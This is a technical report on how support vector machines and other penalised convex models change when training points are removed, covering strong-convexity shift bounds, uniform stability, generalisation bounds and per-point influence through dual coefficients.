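# How support vector machines and other regularised convex models change when training data are removed: margin and curvature as measures of sensitivity

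## What does it mean to remove a training point, and how is the change measured?

A supervised learning algorithm takes a set of labelled examples and returns a rule for labelling new ones. If we delete one example and run the algorithm again, the rule usually changes slightly. The size of the change depends on the algorithm, the deleted example and the remaining examples. This change is unusually easy to analyse for a large family of methods that includes support vector machines, ridge regression and logistic regression. These methods choose the rule by minimising a convex function that depends on the data, usually with a penalty on large parameters.

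The full training set S is a list of n examples z = (x, y). The input x is a vector of numbers, and the label y is a real number in regression and either +1 or −1 in classification. A linear model with parameter vector w outputs the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ at x, and a classifier predicts the sign of that output. The loss ℓ(w, z) measures how badly w does on the example z. Removing a set U of m examples leaves the retained set R = S \ U. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) uses the same three letters for the sets, but its n counts only the retained points.

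### The objective and its curvature

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the parameters with the smallest average loss on the training set. With the penalty added, the objective is

F_S(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w, zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over S and λ > 0 sets the price of large parameters. The vector w_S that minimises it is the empirical risk minimiser. The factor of one half is a matter of taste, but it causes trouble when one compares constants across the literature. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, mostly write the penalty as λ‖w‖², and so do Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, so their λ is half of the λ above.

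A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. Convexity alone does not determine a single minimiser, since the graph may be flat at the bottom. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, identifies this flatness as the core difficulty, because tilting such a function slightly can move the minimiser a long way.

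Strong convexity rules that out. A function f is μ-strongly convex if, for all u and w and every t between 0 and 1,

f(tu + (1−t)w) ≤ t f(u) + (1−t) f(w) − (μ/2) t(1−t)‖u − w‖².

The last term forces the graph to bend away from the straight line by at least a fixed quadratic amount. The penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² is λ-strongly convex, and adding any convex loss to it preserves the property, so F_S is λ-strongly convex whatever the data are. It therefore has exactly one minimiser. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also derive from the definition an inequality on which much of the later theory rests:

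F_S(w) − F_S(w_S) ≥ (λ/2)‖w − w_S‖².

Parameters far from w_S therefore have a noticeably higher objective value. If deleting one example changes the objective only a little, the new minimiser must be close to the old one. *Descent-to-Delete* (2020), a paper on deleting data from trained models, relies on this fact throughout.

The gradient ∇f is the vector of first partial derivatives, and it is zero at an unconstrained minimum of a differentiable function. The Hessian ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how fast the gradient changes as w moves. Here, "curvature" means the Hessian of the training objective. A twice-differentiable function is μ-strongly convex exactly when every eigenvalue of its Hessian is at least μ everywhere. The penalty adds λ to each eigenvalue, and the data may add more.

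The remaining definition limits the influence of a single example by bounding how fast its loss can change with w. A loss is L-Lipschitz if |ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w′, z)| ≤ L‖w − w′‖ for all w and w′. Wherever such a loss has a gradient, the gradient has length at most L.

### Three losses and the support vector machine

In classification, the score of an example is s = y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the predicted label is right. Nearly everything that follows uses one of three losses.

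| Loss | Formula | Slope, as the output varies | Second derivative, as the output varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)² | grows without limit | 1 everywhere |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−s)) | below 1 in size | at most 1/4, fading to 0 for large scores of either sign |
| Hinge | max{0, 1 − s} | 1 in size below s = 1, then 0 | 0, with a kink at s = 1 |

By the chain rule, the gradient of each loss in w is its slope times x, and its Hessian is its second derivative times the matrix xxᵀ. The logistic and hinge losses are therefore B-Lipschitz if every input has length at most B. The squared loss is Lipschitz only when outputs and labels are bounded, so theorems about it usually assume they are. The squared loss has the same curvature at every w, so ridge regression (squared loss plus the penalty) has the closed-form solution w_S = (A + λnI)⁻¹b, where A is the sum of the matrices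 xᵢxᵢᵀ, b is the sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ and I is the identity matrix. The hinge loss has no curvature away from its kink and no derivative at the kink, and this kink causes most of the special behaviour of support vector machines when training points are removed.

The hard-margin support vector machine applies to data that a hyperplane can separate without error. It minimises ‖w‖² subject to a score of at least 1 for every training point. The distance from x to the hyperplane is |⟨w, x⟩|/‖w‖, so at the solution the closest points lie at distance 1/‖w‖. This distance is the margin γ, so minimising ‖w‖ maximises the margin. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that a margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the inputs, because multiplying every input by ten also multiplies the margin by ten without otherwise changing the problem.

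Real data are seldom separable, so the soft-margin version lets points fall short of a score of 1, with a loss equal to the shortfall. This is the hinge loss, so the soft-margin machine is F_S with the hinge loss. In both versions the solution is a weighted sum of training inputs, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with dual coefficients αᵢ ≥ 0. The points with αᵢ > 0 are the support vectors. Many implementations add an unpenalised constant offset b to the output. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove their results for the machine without b and leave open whether b could be included. Adding a constant feature to every input restores an offset, but the penalty then applies to it as well as to the other parameters.

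A linear rule on the raw inputs is often too weak. For example, if the whole numbers from −10 to 10 are labelled +1 when they lie more than 2 from zero and −1 otherwise, no single threshold separates the two classes, but a straight line does after the map x ↦ (x, x²). Kernel methods apply such a map ψ into a feature space, which may have infinite dimension, without computing it. The minimiser is always a weighted sum of the vectors ψ(xᵢ), so training and prediction need only inner products, which the kernel K(x, x′) = ⟨ψ(x), ψ(x′)⟩ supplies. All the definitions above carry over, with √K(x, x) in place of the length of x. For the Gaussian kernel, √K(x, x) equals 1 for every input, so the mapped inputs are automatically bounded.

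### Parameters, predictions and losses

Refitting after a removal turns w_S into w_R. The most direct measure of the change is the removal shift, ‖w_S − w_R‖. Someone who uses the model may care more about its output at a particular x, or about the loss there. If all inputs have length at most B, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|⟨w_S, x⟩ − ⟨w_R, x⟩| ≤ B‖w_S − w_R‖,

and the Lipschitz condition gives

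|ℓ(w_S, z) − ℓ(w_R, z)| ≤ L‖w_S − w_R‖.

A bound on the shift in the weights also bounds the change in any prediction and any loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves stability by first using curvature to show that the two minimisers are close, then using the Lipschitz property to show that the loss changes little. If the weights shift by 0.01 and no input is longer than 5, no output or hinge loss changes by more than 0.05.

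A large change in parameters does not imply a large change in predictions, so distance in parameters can overstate what a user of the model would notice. For example, if a text classifier has one weight per word and the removed document was the only training document containing a rare word, the penalty makes that word's weight zero after refitting. This adds to the parameter shift but does not affect predictions for documents without the word.

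A predicted label flips only if the output crosses zero, so in the numerical example every point whose output was further than 0.05 from zero keeps its label. For a point almost on the boundary, an arbitrarily small shift can be enough to flip the label. This is a problem for the 0–1 loss, which counts an error as 1 and a correct label as 0. Bousquet and Elisseeff show that the worst-case change in this loss is either 0 or 1, and that it is 0 only if the algorithm returns the same classifier whatever data it sees. They instead measure the change in the real-valued output, and use a clipped loss that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the score rises from zero to a chosen threshold. If no output changes by more than β, the clipped loss changes by at most β divided by the threshold.

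Definitions of stability also differ in where they measure the loss and over which datasets. One of Bousquet and Elisseeff's definitions averages the change in loss over random training sets and a fresh test point, and another averages it at the removed point. Their strictest definition, uniform stability, requires a single bound on the change that holds for every dataset, removed point and test point. Uniform stability implies the averaged versions, and it follows from the second inequality above whenever a bound on the removal shift holds for all datasets.

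### Removing, adding and replacing

Adding a point reverses a removal, so the distance between w_R and w_S is the same in either direction. The worst cases differ because a removal from a given S is limited to the n points in it, while an addition to a given R could be any possible point.

Replacing a point swaps one example for another and leaves n unchanged. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a removal bound of β gives a replacement bound of 2β by the triangle inequality, as Bousquet and Elisseeff note. A replacement bound does not in general imply a removal bound. For example, the output of an algorithm that returns a vector depending only on n would not change under replacement, but could change greatly under removal. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David work with replacement, whereas Heinzler and colleagues count additions and removals, so a replacement is two steps. Comparing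 their constants without allowing for this can introduce an error of a factor of two.

### What happens to the 1/n

Removing a point from an average leaves a choice open. One can keep the factor 1/n and just delete the term, or one can take a new average over the n − 1 points that remain:

fixed: (1/n) Σ_R ℓ(w, zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

retaken: (1/(n−1)) Σ_R ℓ(w, zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Under the retaken convention, each remaining loss gains a little weight against the penalty. For example, suppose we use the hinge loss in one dimension with λ = 2 and ten examples labelled +1, nine at x = 1 and one at x = 4. The solution is w = 9/(2·10) = 0.45. The point at x = 4 has a score of 1.8, so its loss is zero and it contributes nothing to the gradient. Removing it leaves w at 0.45 under the fixed convention but moves w to 9/(2·9) = 0.5 under the retaken convention.

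Removing the point moved the solution only because it reweighted the remaining points, since the point's own loss gradient was zero. For such a point, strong convexity limits the movement to ‖w_S‖/(n−1), and the example attains this limit. Nearly every removal from a soft-margin machine causes some movement of this kind. The exceptions are solutions held fixed by points with a score of exactly 1. With λ = 0.5 in the same example, w equals 1 before and after the removal under either convention. The hard-margin machine does not average losses, so a removal only deletes a constraint.

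Support vector machine software usually states the problem as ½‖w‖² plus a constant C times the sum of the hinge losses. Dividing F_S by λ shows that C = 1/(λn), so holding C fixed when a point is removed is equivalent to the fixed convention. The scikit-learn documentation page *Scaling the regularization parameter for SVCs* points out that the data term then grows with the number of samples while the penalty does not. *Machine Unlearning of Traffic State Estimation and Prediction* (2025) also holds C fixed and puts a separate weight on one point's hinge term. Lowering that weight from 1 to 0 removes the point gradually. Bousquet and Elisseeff also keep 1/n after a removal.

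The other convention appears mainly in papers on deletion. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty of (λn/2)‖w‖² to the summed loss, and this penalty becomes (λ(n−1)/2)‖w‖² when a point is removed. The paper's correction for a removed point therefore includes the term λw_S as well as the gradient of that point's loss. Heinzler and colleagues also average over the retained set. For a Lipschitz loss, the choice of convention affects constants but not the order of magnitude, since ‖w_S‖ is at most L/λ. However, the choice matters for any claim that a removal changes nothing at all. This report uses the fixed convention by default from here on.

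### What the bounds are for

The oldest use of these measurements is to predict how a model will do on new data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that the expected gap between a model's error on fresh data and its error on the training set equals the expected rise in loss at a training point when a fresh example replaces that point in training. A related estimate, the leave-one-out error, removes each point in turn, refits the model, and tests it on the point removed. Cauwenberghs and Poggio compute this error exactly for support vector machines in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* by "unlearning" each point, which avoids training from scratch each time.

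The second use is privacy, where random noise scaled to the largest possible shift can hide whether any one person's record was in the data. The third is honouring deletion requests. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure, and Heinzler and colleagues add that an operator may also have to remove poisoned and copyrighted examples. The change in loss matters for test error, but privacy and deletion depend on the parameters themselves, because anyone holding the model can inspect them, and even a small shift may reveal that a person's record was used. Guo and colleagues describe a penalised regression in which each example has its own feature. The weight on that feature is zero if the example was absent, so any leftover weight, however small, reveals that it was there.

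## How far can the solution move when one point is removed?

Removing a point takes one term, with weight 1/n, out of the objective. If the losses are L-Lipschitz, the slope of that term is at most L/n everywhere. The penalty gives the objective curvature of at least λ, so the objective rises at least quadratically in every direction from its minimiser. The minimiser can therefore move by at most L/(λn). The short proof of this bound uses no derivatives, so it also covers the hinge loss, which has a kink.

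### The derivation

Let z be the removed point and d the removal shift ‖w_S − w_R‖, under the fixed convention. F_S and F_R are both λ-strongly convex, and each solution minimises its own objective. Applying the quadratic growth inequality from the previous section once at each minimiser gives

F_S(w_R) − F_S(w_S) ≥ (λ/2)d²

F_R(w_S) − F_R(w_R) ≥ (λ/2)d².

Now add the two lines. F_S and F_R differ only by the term (1/n)ℓ(w, z), so everything else on the left cancels:

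(1/n)[ℓ(w_R, z) − ℓ(w_S, z)] ≥ λd².

So the loss at the removed point can never fall when we refit without it. The Lipschitz condition caps the left side at Ld/n, and dividing by λd gives

‖w_S − w_R‖ ≤ L/(λn).

If the average is retaken over the n − 1 remaining points, the two objectives differ by 1/n times the difference between the loss at z and the average loss over R. A difference of two L-Lipschitz functions is 2L-Lipschitz, so the same steps give 2L/(λn). The second L comes from the extra weight that each remaining point gains. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, state the bound with this factor of two and conclude from it that a test of a deletion method needs the unedited model as a control, because that model may already be very close to the retrained one.

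For differentiable losses there is a shorter route, through a lemma in *A Central Limit Theorem for Regularized M-Estimators* (2026): the minimiser of a κ-strongly convex function lies within ‖gradient at w‖/κ of any point w. Apply this to F_R at w = w_S. The gradient of F_S is zero there, so the gradient of F_R is −(1/n)∇ℓ(w_S, z), and

‖w_S − w_R‖ ≤ ‖∇ℓ(w_S, z)‖/(λn).

This version needs only the trained model and the point in question, and it never exceeds L/(λn). For support vector machines it is often much tighter, because many points have a zero gradient. *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction* (2025) likewise gives every point its own Lipschitz constant, which can yield sharper bounds than a single worst-case constant.

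The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so it holds even in the infinite-dimensional feature space of a Gaussian kernel. For any dataset, ‖w_S‖ is at most L/λ, so any two solutions are at most 2L/λ apart. The bound for a retaken average is exactly 1/n of that distance. With L = 1, λ = 0.02 and n = 10,000, all solutions lie in a ball of radius 50, and removing one point moves the solution by at most 0.005 under the fixed convention. Curvature from the data can tighten the bound but never loosen it, because the proof also works with any larger strong convexity constant in place of λ.

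### An example with and without the penalty

Suppose w is a single number between −1 and 1, and the training set has k examples with loss +w, k with loss −w, and one with loss w/2. Then n = 2k + 1 and every loss is 1-Lipschitz. The losses sum to w/2, so without a penalty the minimiser is −1. Removing one of the +w examples changes the sum to −w/2 and moves the minimiser to +1, the opposite end of the interval. This happens however large k is, because the +w and −w losses cancel and the minimiser depends only on what is left over.

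On this interval, each of these losses differs from a hinge loss only by a constant. The loss +w corresponds to 1 + w, the hinge loss of a point at x = 1 with label −1. The loss −w corresponds to a point at x = 1 with label +1, and w/2 to a point at x = 1/2 with label −1. The jump therefore changes the classifier from one that labels every positive input −1 to one that labels every positive input +1.

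With the penalty (λ/2)w² added, the objective before the removal is w/(2n) + (λ/2)w², which has its minimiser at −1/(2λn). After the removal, the minimiser is +1/(2λn). The solution therefore moves by 1/(λn), which equals L/(λn) with L = 1, so no better constant is possible. This calculation requires λn ≥ 1/2. For smaller λn, the two minimisers lie at opposite ends of the interval, and the solution still moves by 2 despite the penalty.

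The factor of two for a retaken average is also exact. Consider the hinge loss with λ = 2 and n = 10 points at x = 1, nine labelled +1 and one labelled −1. The solution is 0.4. Removing the point labelled −1 moves the solution to 0.45 under the fixed convention, which still divides by 10, and to 0.5 under the retaken one, which divides by 9. The shifts of 0.05 and 0.1 equal the two bounds.

Irrelevant features can produce a fine balance of losses like this one, as Rubinstein and Simma (2010) point out in *On the Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization*. They studied how often such ties matter for unpenalised learning over a finite set of classifiers. In the simplest case, the learner outputs the majority label of its training set. If both labels are equally likely in the population, the two possible outputs have the same true error, and the chance that replacing one example flips the output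 is about 1/√(2πn), or 0.4% at n = 10,000. If one label is more common, the chance falls exponentially with n. Rubinstein and Simma proved that the slow 1/√n rate holds for every finite class with more than one best classifier. More data therefore makes a jump rarer but not smaller. A strongly convex penalty removes the ties, and *A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability* (2026) uses one for this purpose in convex problems with many minimisers.

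### The theorem of 2002

Bousquet and Elisseeff proved the bound in a form that covers kernel methods. They assume that the loss is convex in the model's output and changes by at most σ per unit of output, and that the kernel satisfies K(x, x) ≤ κ². Their Theorem 22 then bounds the change in loss at any test point by σ²κ²/(2λn). Their λ is half of ours, so in the notation used here

β ≤ σ²κ²/(λn).

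This is the bound derived above with L = σκ. One factor of L limits the parameter shift, and the other converts that shift into a change in loss. For the hinge loss, σ = 1, so neither the loss nor the output changes by more than κ²/(λn) at any point.

Bousquet and Elisseeff's proof uses strong convexity without naming it. They moved each solution a small step t towards the other, used convexity to cancel the losses at the retained points, and obtained the squared distance between the solutions from the penalty. Just before the last step, the proof gives λn‖w_S − w_R‖² ≤ σ|⟨w_S − w_R, x⟩| in the notation used here, where x is the removed input. The shift is therefore small whenever the model's output at the removed input hardly changes.

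The squared loss is Lipschitz only while both labels and outputs stay bounded. Comparing F_S(w_S) with F_S(0) bounds the outputs. If the loss is ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)², inputs have length at most B and labels have size at most Y, then F_S(0) ≤ Y²/2, so ‖w_S‖ ≤ Y/√λ and L ≤ BY(1 + B/√λ). The shift bound then grows like λ^(−3/2) as λ shrinks, compared with λ^(−1) for the hinge loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff take the slope of their squared loss to be twice the largest label, which is right only if the outputs also stay within the range of the labels.

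Published bounds for replacing a point differ in their constants. The triangle inequality gives 2L²/(λn), and replacing a +w with a −w in the example above attains this bound. In *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Feldman and Vondrák (2018) define stability by replacement but quote 1/(λn) for L = 1, which is correct only for removals. In *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019), they quote 4/(λn) for strongly convex losses, which is valid but larger than necessary.

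### Three kinds of stability

Theorem 22 holds for every dataset, every removed point and every test point. Many learning methods satisfy only a weaker condition, and Bousquet and Elisseeff compare several definitions of stability. Δ(S, i, z) denotes the loss at z of the model trained on S, minus the loss at z of the model trained on S without its i-th point.

| Notion | What must be at most β, for every i |
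|---|---|
| Hypothesis stability | the average of \|Δ(S, i, z)\| over random S and z |
| Error stability | for every S, the size of the average of Δ(S, i, z) over random z |
| Uniform stability | for every S and every z, \|Δ(S, i, z)\| |

Uniform stability implies both hypothesis stability and error stability. Error stability is the weakest of the three in one respect, because it takes the absolute value after averaging, so a rise in loss at one test point can cancel a fall at another. For example, when labels are balanced, both possible outputs of the majority-label rule have a true error of one half. The rule therefore has perfect error stability (β = 0) even when removing a point reverses its prediction at every input, although hypothesis stability does reflect this change.

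Bousquet and Elisseeff state that hypothesis stability implies error stability. This is true if error stability also averages over S, but not under the definition in the table, which requires the bound to hold for every S. For example, a rule that gives the same output on every dataset except a very improbable one has excellent hypothesis stability, but that one dataset can give it poor error stability.

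Nearest-neighbour classification, which labels an input by a vote among the k closest training points, is stable on average but not in the worst case. Bousquet and Elisseeff quote a 1979 result of Devroye and Wagner that its hypothesis stability, the average measure, is at most (4/n)√(k/2π) under the 0–1 loss, since removing a random training point seldom changes the neighbours of a random input. Its uniform stability, the worst-case measure, is trivial, even when they measure the vote on a continuous scale.

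No experiment can establish uniform stability, because it also covers datasets that nobody has drawn. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (Barber, 2026) notes that even weaker notions of stability are known to be impossible to certify empirically when data are limited. Barber's remedy for a complicated algorithm is to run it on many perturbed versions of the data and combine the results, which gives a stable output whatever the base algorithm does. Penalised convex models don't need this procedure, because their stability bound already follows from λ, L and n.

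### Why counting errors defeats uniform stability

The worst-case change in the 0–1 loss, β, is either 0 or 1. If it is 0, removing a point never changes any predicted label, because a changed label at some x would change the loss at (x, +1) by 1. Two datasets that differ in one example become identical once that example is removed from each, so both must produce the same classifier. Replacing examples one at a time turns any dataset into any other of the same size, so the algorithm must return the same classifier for all of them. Any algorithm whose classifier depends on the training examples therefore has β = 1.

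A penalty cannot prevent this. In the example above, the penalty reduced the shift to 1/(λn), but the weight still went from −1/(2λn) to +1/(2λn). This change of sign reversed the predicted label of every positive input. The penalty does guarantee that the outputs before and after the removal are tiny.

The clipped loss of the previous section makes use of this, because it falls gradually from 1 at a score of zero to 0 at a threshold θ. In the example, the clipped loss at x = 1 with label +1 is 1 before the removal and 1 − 1/(2λnθ) afterwards, if the new score is below θ. The loss at a score just above zero is still close to 1, so moving between zero and such a score changes the loss very little.

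The clipped loss is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, so an upper bound on its expected value is also an upper bound on the true error rate. However, correctly classified training points with scores below θ count partly as errors. A small θ reduces this effect but increases β/θ, the stability constant of the clipped loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff also prove a version of the bound that allows θ to be chosen after seeing the data, with somewhat larger constants and an extra term that grows extremely slowly as θ shrinks. In their 2018 paper, Feldman and Vondrák mention the alternative of letting the classifier predict at random and measuring its expected 0–1 loss, which can vary smoothly.

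### From stability to error on new data

The generalisation gap is the expected loss on a fresh example minus the average training loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff bound it for a loss between 0 and M. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

gap ≤ 2β + (4nβ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The gap between expected loss and training loss is a function of n independent examples, and its mean is at most 2β. Replacing one example changes the expected loss by at most 2β and the training loss by at most 2β + M/n, so it changes the gap by at most 4β + M/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to functions that no single input can change much, then bounds the probability that the gap exceeds its mean by a given amount.

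Take a support vector machine with kernel bound κ = 1, their λ = 0.01 (0.02 in ours) and n = 10,000. Then β is 0.005. With a clipping threshold of 1, so that M = 1, and δ = 0.05, the bound is

0.01 + 201 × 0.0122 ≈ 2.47.

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative. The bound on the average gap is only 0.01, and the high-probability part makes the total too large. At this λ, the total falls below 1 at about 61,000 examples and reaches 0.1 at about six million.

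A fixed λ is the favourable case. In practice the penalty should weaken as data accumulate, and Feldman and Vondrák explain that for general convex Lipschitz losses the best guarantee comes from λ of order 1/√n. If L = 1 and λ = 1/√n, then β is also 1/√n, and the term with 4nβ is about 4.9 for every n, so adding data never makes the bound useful.

The 2002 proof loses a factor of √n because it allows for the worst case at every example at once. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) shows that, up to a small error, n times the gap is a sum of n terms, one for each training example, with that example replaced by a fresh one during training. Each term has mean zero whatever the other examples are, and changing one of those others barely affects it, so the covariance of any two terms is at most of order β². The roughly n² pairs contribute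 about n²β² to the variance of the sum, and the terms' own variances contribute about n. Taking the square root and dividing by n gives a typical gap of order β + 1/√n. The 2002 proof would give the same answer if all the stability terms were copies of one random variable.

Feldman and Vondrák used this near-independence in 2018 to prove that the average squared gap is at most 16(2β)² + 2/n for losses between 0 and 1. In 2019 they proved a bound that holds with high probability. Their proof alternates between cutting the dataset into smaller blocks and narrowing the range of the loss. This recursion has about log n levels, which puts a factor of log n into the bound. Bousquet and colleagues found a much shorter proof with one fewer logarithm and asked whether the last one could be removed. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed it in August 2026 in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds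 for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*.

The table gives the four bounds for the same support vector machine at δ = 0.05. Each bound adds a sampling term of order √(log(1/δ)/n) to its stability term. The entries use the replacement constant 2β, except the two proved values in the first row, which come from the formula above and use the removal constant β.

| Bound | Order of the stability term | n = 10,000, constants set to 1 | n = 10,000, proved constants | n = 1,000,000, proved constants |
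|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | β√(n log(1/δ)) | 1.75 | 2.47 | 0.25 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | β log n log(n/δ) | 1.14 | 137 | 2.9 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | β log n log(1/δ) | 0.29 | 52 | 0.76 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | β log(1/δ) | 0.05 | 4.6 | 0.05 |

The column with constants set to 1 shows how the rates have improved, and it is the usual comparison. With the proved constants, all four bounds exceed 1 at 10,000 examples, and the oldest is the smallest. At a million examples, only the August 2026 bound is smaller than the oldest.

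Chebyshev's inequality, a much simpler tool, gives tighter bounds at this confidence level. It turns a bound on the average squared gap into a probability bound, and with Feldman and Vondrák's 2018 result it gives 0.19 at 10,000 examples and 0.007 at a million. Even the Chebyshev bound in the 2002 paper, which needs only an averaged form of stability, gives 0.78 at 10,000. But Chebyshev bounds grow like 1/√δ, while the others grow with log(1/δ), so they are weaker when δ must be very small, as it must when someone trains many models and keeps the best. Suppose an analyst compares 1,000 settings on a million examples, with the same stability for each, and wants all the bounds to hold at once with probability 95%. Each bound then needs δ = 0.00005, where Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.21 and the logarithm-free bound gives 0.12.

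### What uniform stability alone cannot give

The remaining stability term, β log(1/δ), cannot be improved without further assumptions. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, showed that a gap of order β + 1/√n can occur with constant probability, but left open whether the gap must also grow as δ shrinks. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, settled this. For each n and each level of stability, he constructed a single learning problem whose gap matches the upper bound up to constant factors for every δ down to about e^(−cn), where c is a fixed constant.

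The construction uses a very large number of random ±1 features, typically exponential in n. Occasionally, one feature is far out of balance in the training sample by chance. The learner's response grows gradually with this imbalance, so no single example changes it by much. The training loss is then misleadingly low, while the loss on fresh data stays the same. Dewasurendra describes the learner as adversarial, and nobody would use it in practice, so the result does not show that a support vector machine behaves this badly. It shows that an analysis which applies a general theorem using only β and the range of the loss must keep the term β log(1/δ). A sharper guarantee has to use another property of the algorithm, such as its curvature.

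For strongly convex problems, there are guarantees with no 1/√n term for the excess risk, which is the expected loss of the fitted model minus the lowest expected loss that any parameter vector achieves. When the losses are λ-strongly convex and L-Lipschitz, the average excess risk is of order L²/(λn). Under strong convexity, a model with small excess risk must have parameters close to the best ones, so the sampling noise that matters shrinks as the fitted model approaches them. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, proved that this rate holds with high probability, up to an extra factor of log n log(1/δ). In November 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, in *Algorithmic Stability I*, removed the log n here as well, which leaves L² log(1/δ)/(λn). With L = 1, λ = 0.02, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, that expression is about 0.015,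 before a constant factor. When the strong convexity comes from the penalty, the excess risk is measured against the lowest penalised expected loss, so the bound doesn't include the error that the penalty itself introduces.

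## Which training points matter to a support vector machine?

The bound L/(λn) is the same for every training point because it uses only the steepest slope the loss can have. In a support vector machine, however, some training points matter much more than others. Many can be removed without changing the solution, and the trained model already shows which ones.

### Three groups of points

Let sᵢ = yᵢ⟨w_S, xᵢ⟩ be the score of point i. The hinge loss has gradient −yᵢxᵢ when the score is below 1 and zero when it is above 1. At a score of exactly 1 the loss has a kink, and every slope between those two values counts as a gradient there. So each point contributes a gradient −αᵢyᵢxᵢ for some αᵢ between 0 and 1. At the minimiser, the average of these gradients cancels the gradient of the penalty, λw_S, which gives

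w_S = (1/(λn)) Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ.

The αᵢ are the dual coefficients divided by 1/(λn), so they run from 0 to 1. Software usually omits this division, so its coefficients run from 0 to C = 1/(λn).

| Score | Position | Dual coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Correct side, beyond the margin boundary | 0 |
| Exactly 1 | On the margin boundary | Any value from 0 to 1 |
| Below 1 | Inside the margin or misclassified | 1 |

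Because coefficients cannot exceed 1, a badly misclassified point has no more weight in the solution than one just inside the margin. Steinwart (2003), in *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines*, proves the same rule for convex losses in general, namely that a point's coefficient is the slope of the loss at its score. Points can have zero coefficients under the hinge loss because part of it is flat. The logistic loss has a nonzero slope everywhere, so it makes every training point a support vector.

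Points on the margin boundary usually have coefficients strictly between 0 and 1, but Pontil and Verri (1997), in *Properties of Support Vector Machines*, note that in degenerate cases their coefficients can be exactly 0 or 1. They also show that in m dimensions at most m + 1 points can have intermediate coefficients, barring degenerate arrangements such as duplicates. A linear machine with 50 features and 20,000 support vectors therefore has at most 51 with intermediate coefficients, and the rest have a coefficient of 1.

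If we delete a point whose coefficient is zero and keep the other coefficients, the sum that defines w_S loses only a zero term, so w_S does not change. The remaining scores are then also unchanged, and each remaining coefficient still fits its score. The optimality conditions for the retained set therefore hold at w_S. Since F_R is strongly convex, it has only one minimiser, so w_R = w_S. The same argument applies when we delete any number of zero-coefficient points at once. It relies on the fixed convention, because retaking the average would reweight the remaining points.

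Removing a point with a zero coefficient leaves the solution unchanged, but the same can be true of a point with a nonzero coefficient. Suppose two identical points lie on the margin boundary with coefficients 0.3 and 0.4. Giving 0.7 to one and 0 to the other produces the same w_S, so either point can be removed without changing the solution. Removing both may well change it.

### How far each point can move the solution

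The bound ‖∇ℓ(w_S, z)‖/(λn) from the previous section assumed a differentiable loss, but it also holds for the hinge loss, with −αᵢyᵢxᵢ as the gradient at point i. Removing the point leaves F_R with the gradient g = αᵢyᵢxᵢ/n at w_S (strictly a subgradient, because of the kinks), and strong convexity gives

⟨g, w_S − w_R⟩ ≥ λ‖w_S − w_R‖².

The left side is at most ‖g‖‖w_S − w_R‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing gives

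‖w_S − w_R‖ ≤ αᵢ‖xᵢ‖/(λn).

This sharpens the uniform bound by using the point's own length and coefficient. It can also distinguish between points in the same position relative to the margin. For example, two points of equal length on the margin boundary, with coefficients 0.05 and 0.9, have bounds that differ by a factor of 18.

A small example illustrates the bound and its limits. It is a one-dimensional support vector machine with no intercept, λn = 1 and three training points, and its solution is w_S = 1.

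| x | Label | Score | Coefficient | Bound on shift | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The uniform bound would be 2 for all three points. Only the point at 0.5 has a positive loss, but removing it changes nothing, while removing the point at −1, which has zero loss, halves the weight. Ranking the points by their loss, or by how far they fall inside the margin, would therefore give the wrong order of influence.

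Removing the point at 0.5 leaves w at 1 because the coefficient of the point at −1 rises from 0.5 to 1, which also keeps that point's score at 1. More generally, if no point changes group during the removal, every other point on the margin boundary keeps a score of 1, so the change in w must be perpendicular to all of them. Their coefficients adjust to cancel the part of xᵢ that lies in their span, and w moves by a distance of exactly αᵢSᵢ/(λn), where Sᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to that span. The bound above replaces Sᵢ with ‖xᵢ‖, and the two are equal only when xᵢ is perpendicular to all the other margin points.

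### Leave-one-out error without refitting

The leave-one-out error is attractive because its average over random training sets of n points equals the expected test error of a machine trained on n − 1 points. *Choosing Multiple Parameters for Support Vector Machines* (Chapelle, Vapnik and colleagues, 2002) cites Luntz and Brailovsky (1969) for this result. Computing the error directly takes n rounds of training, but using the dual coefficients can make most or all of them unnecessary.

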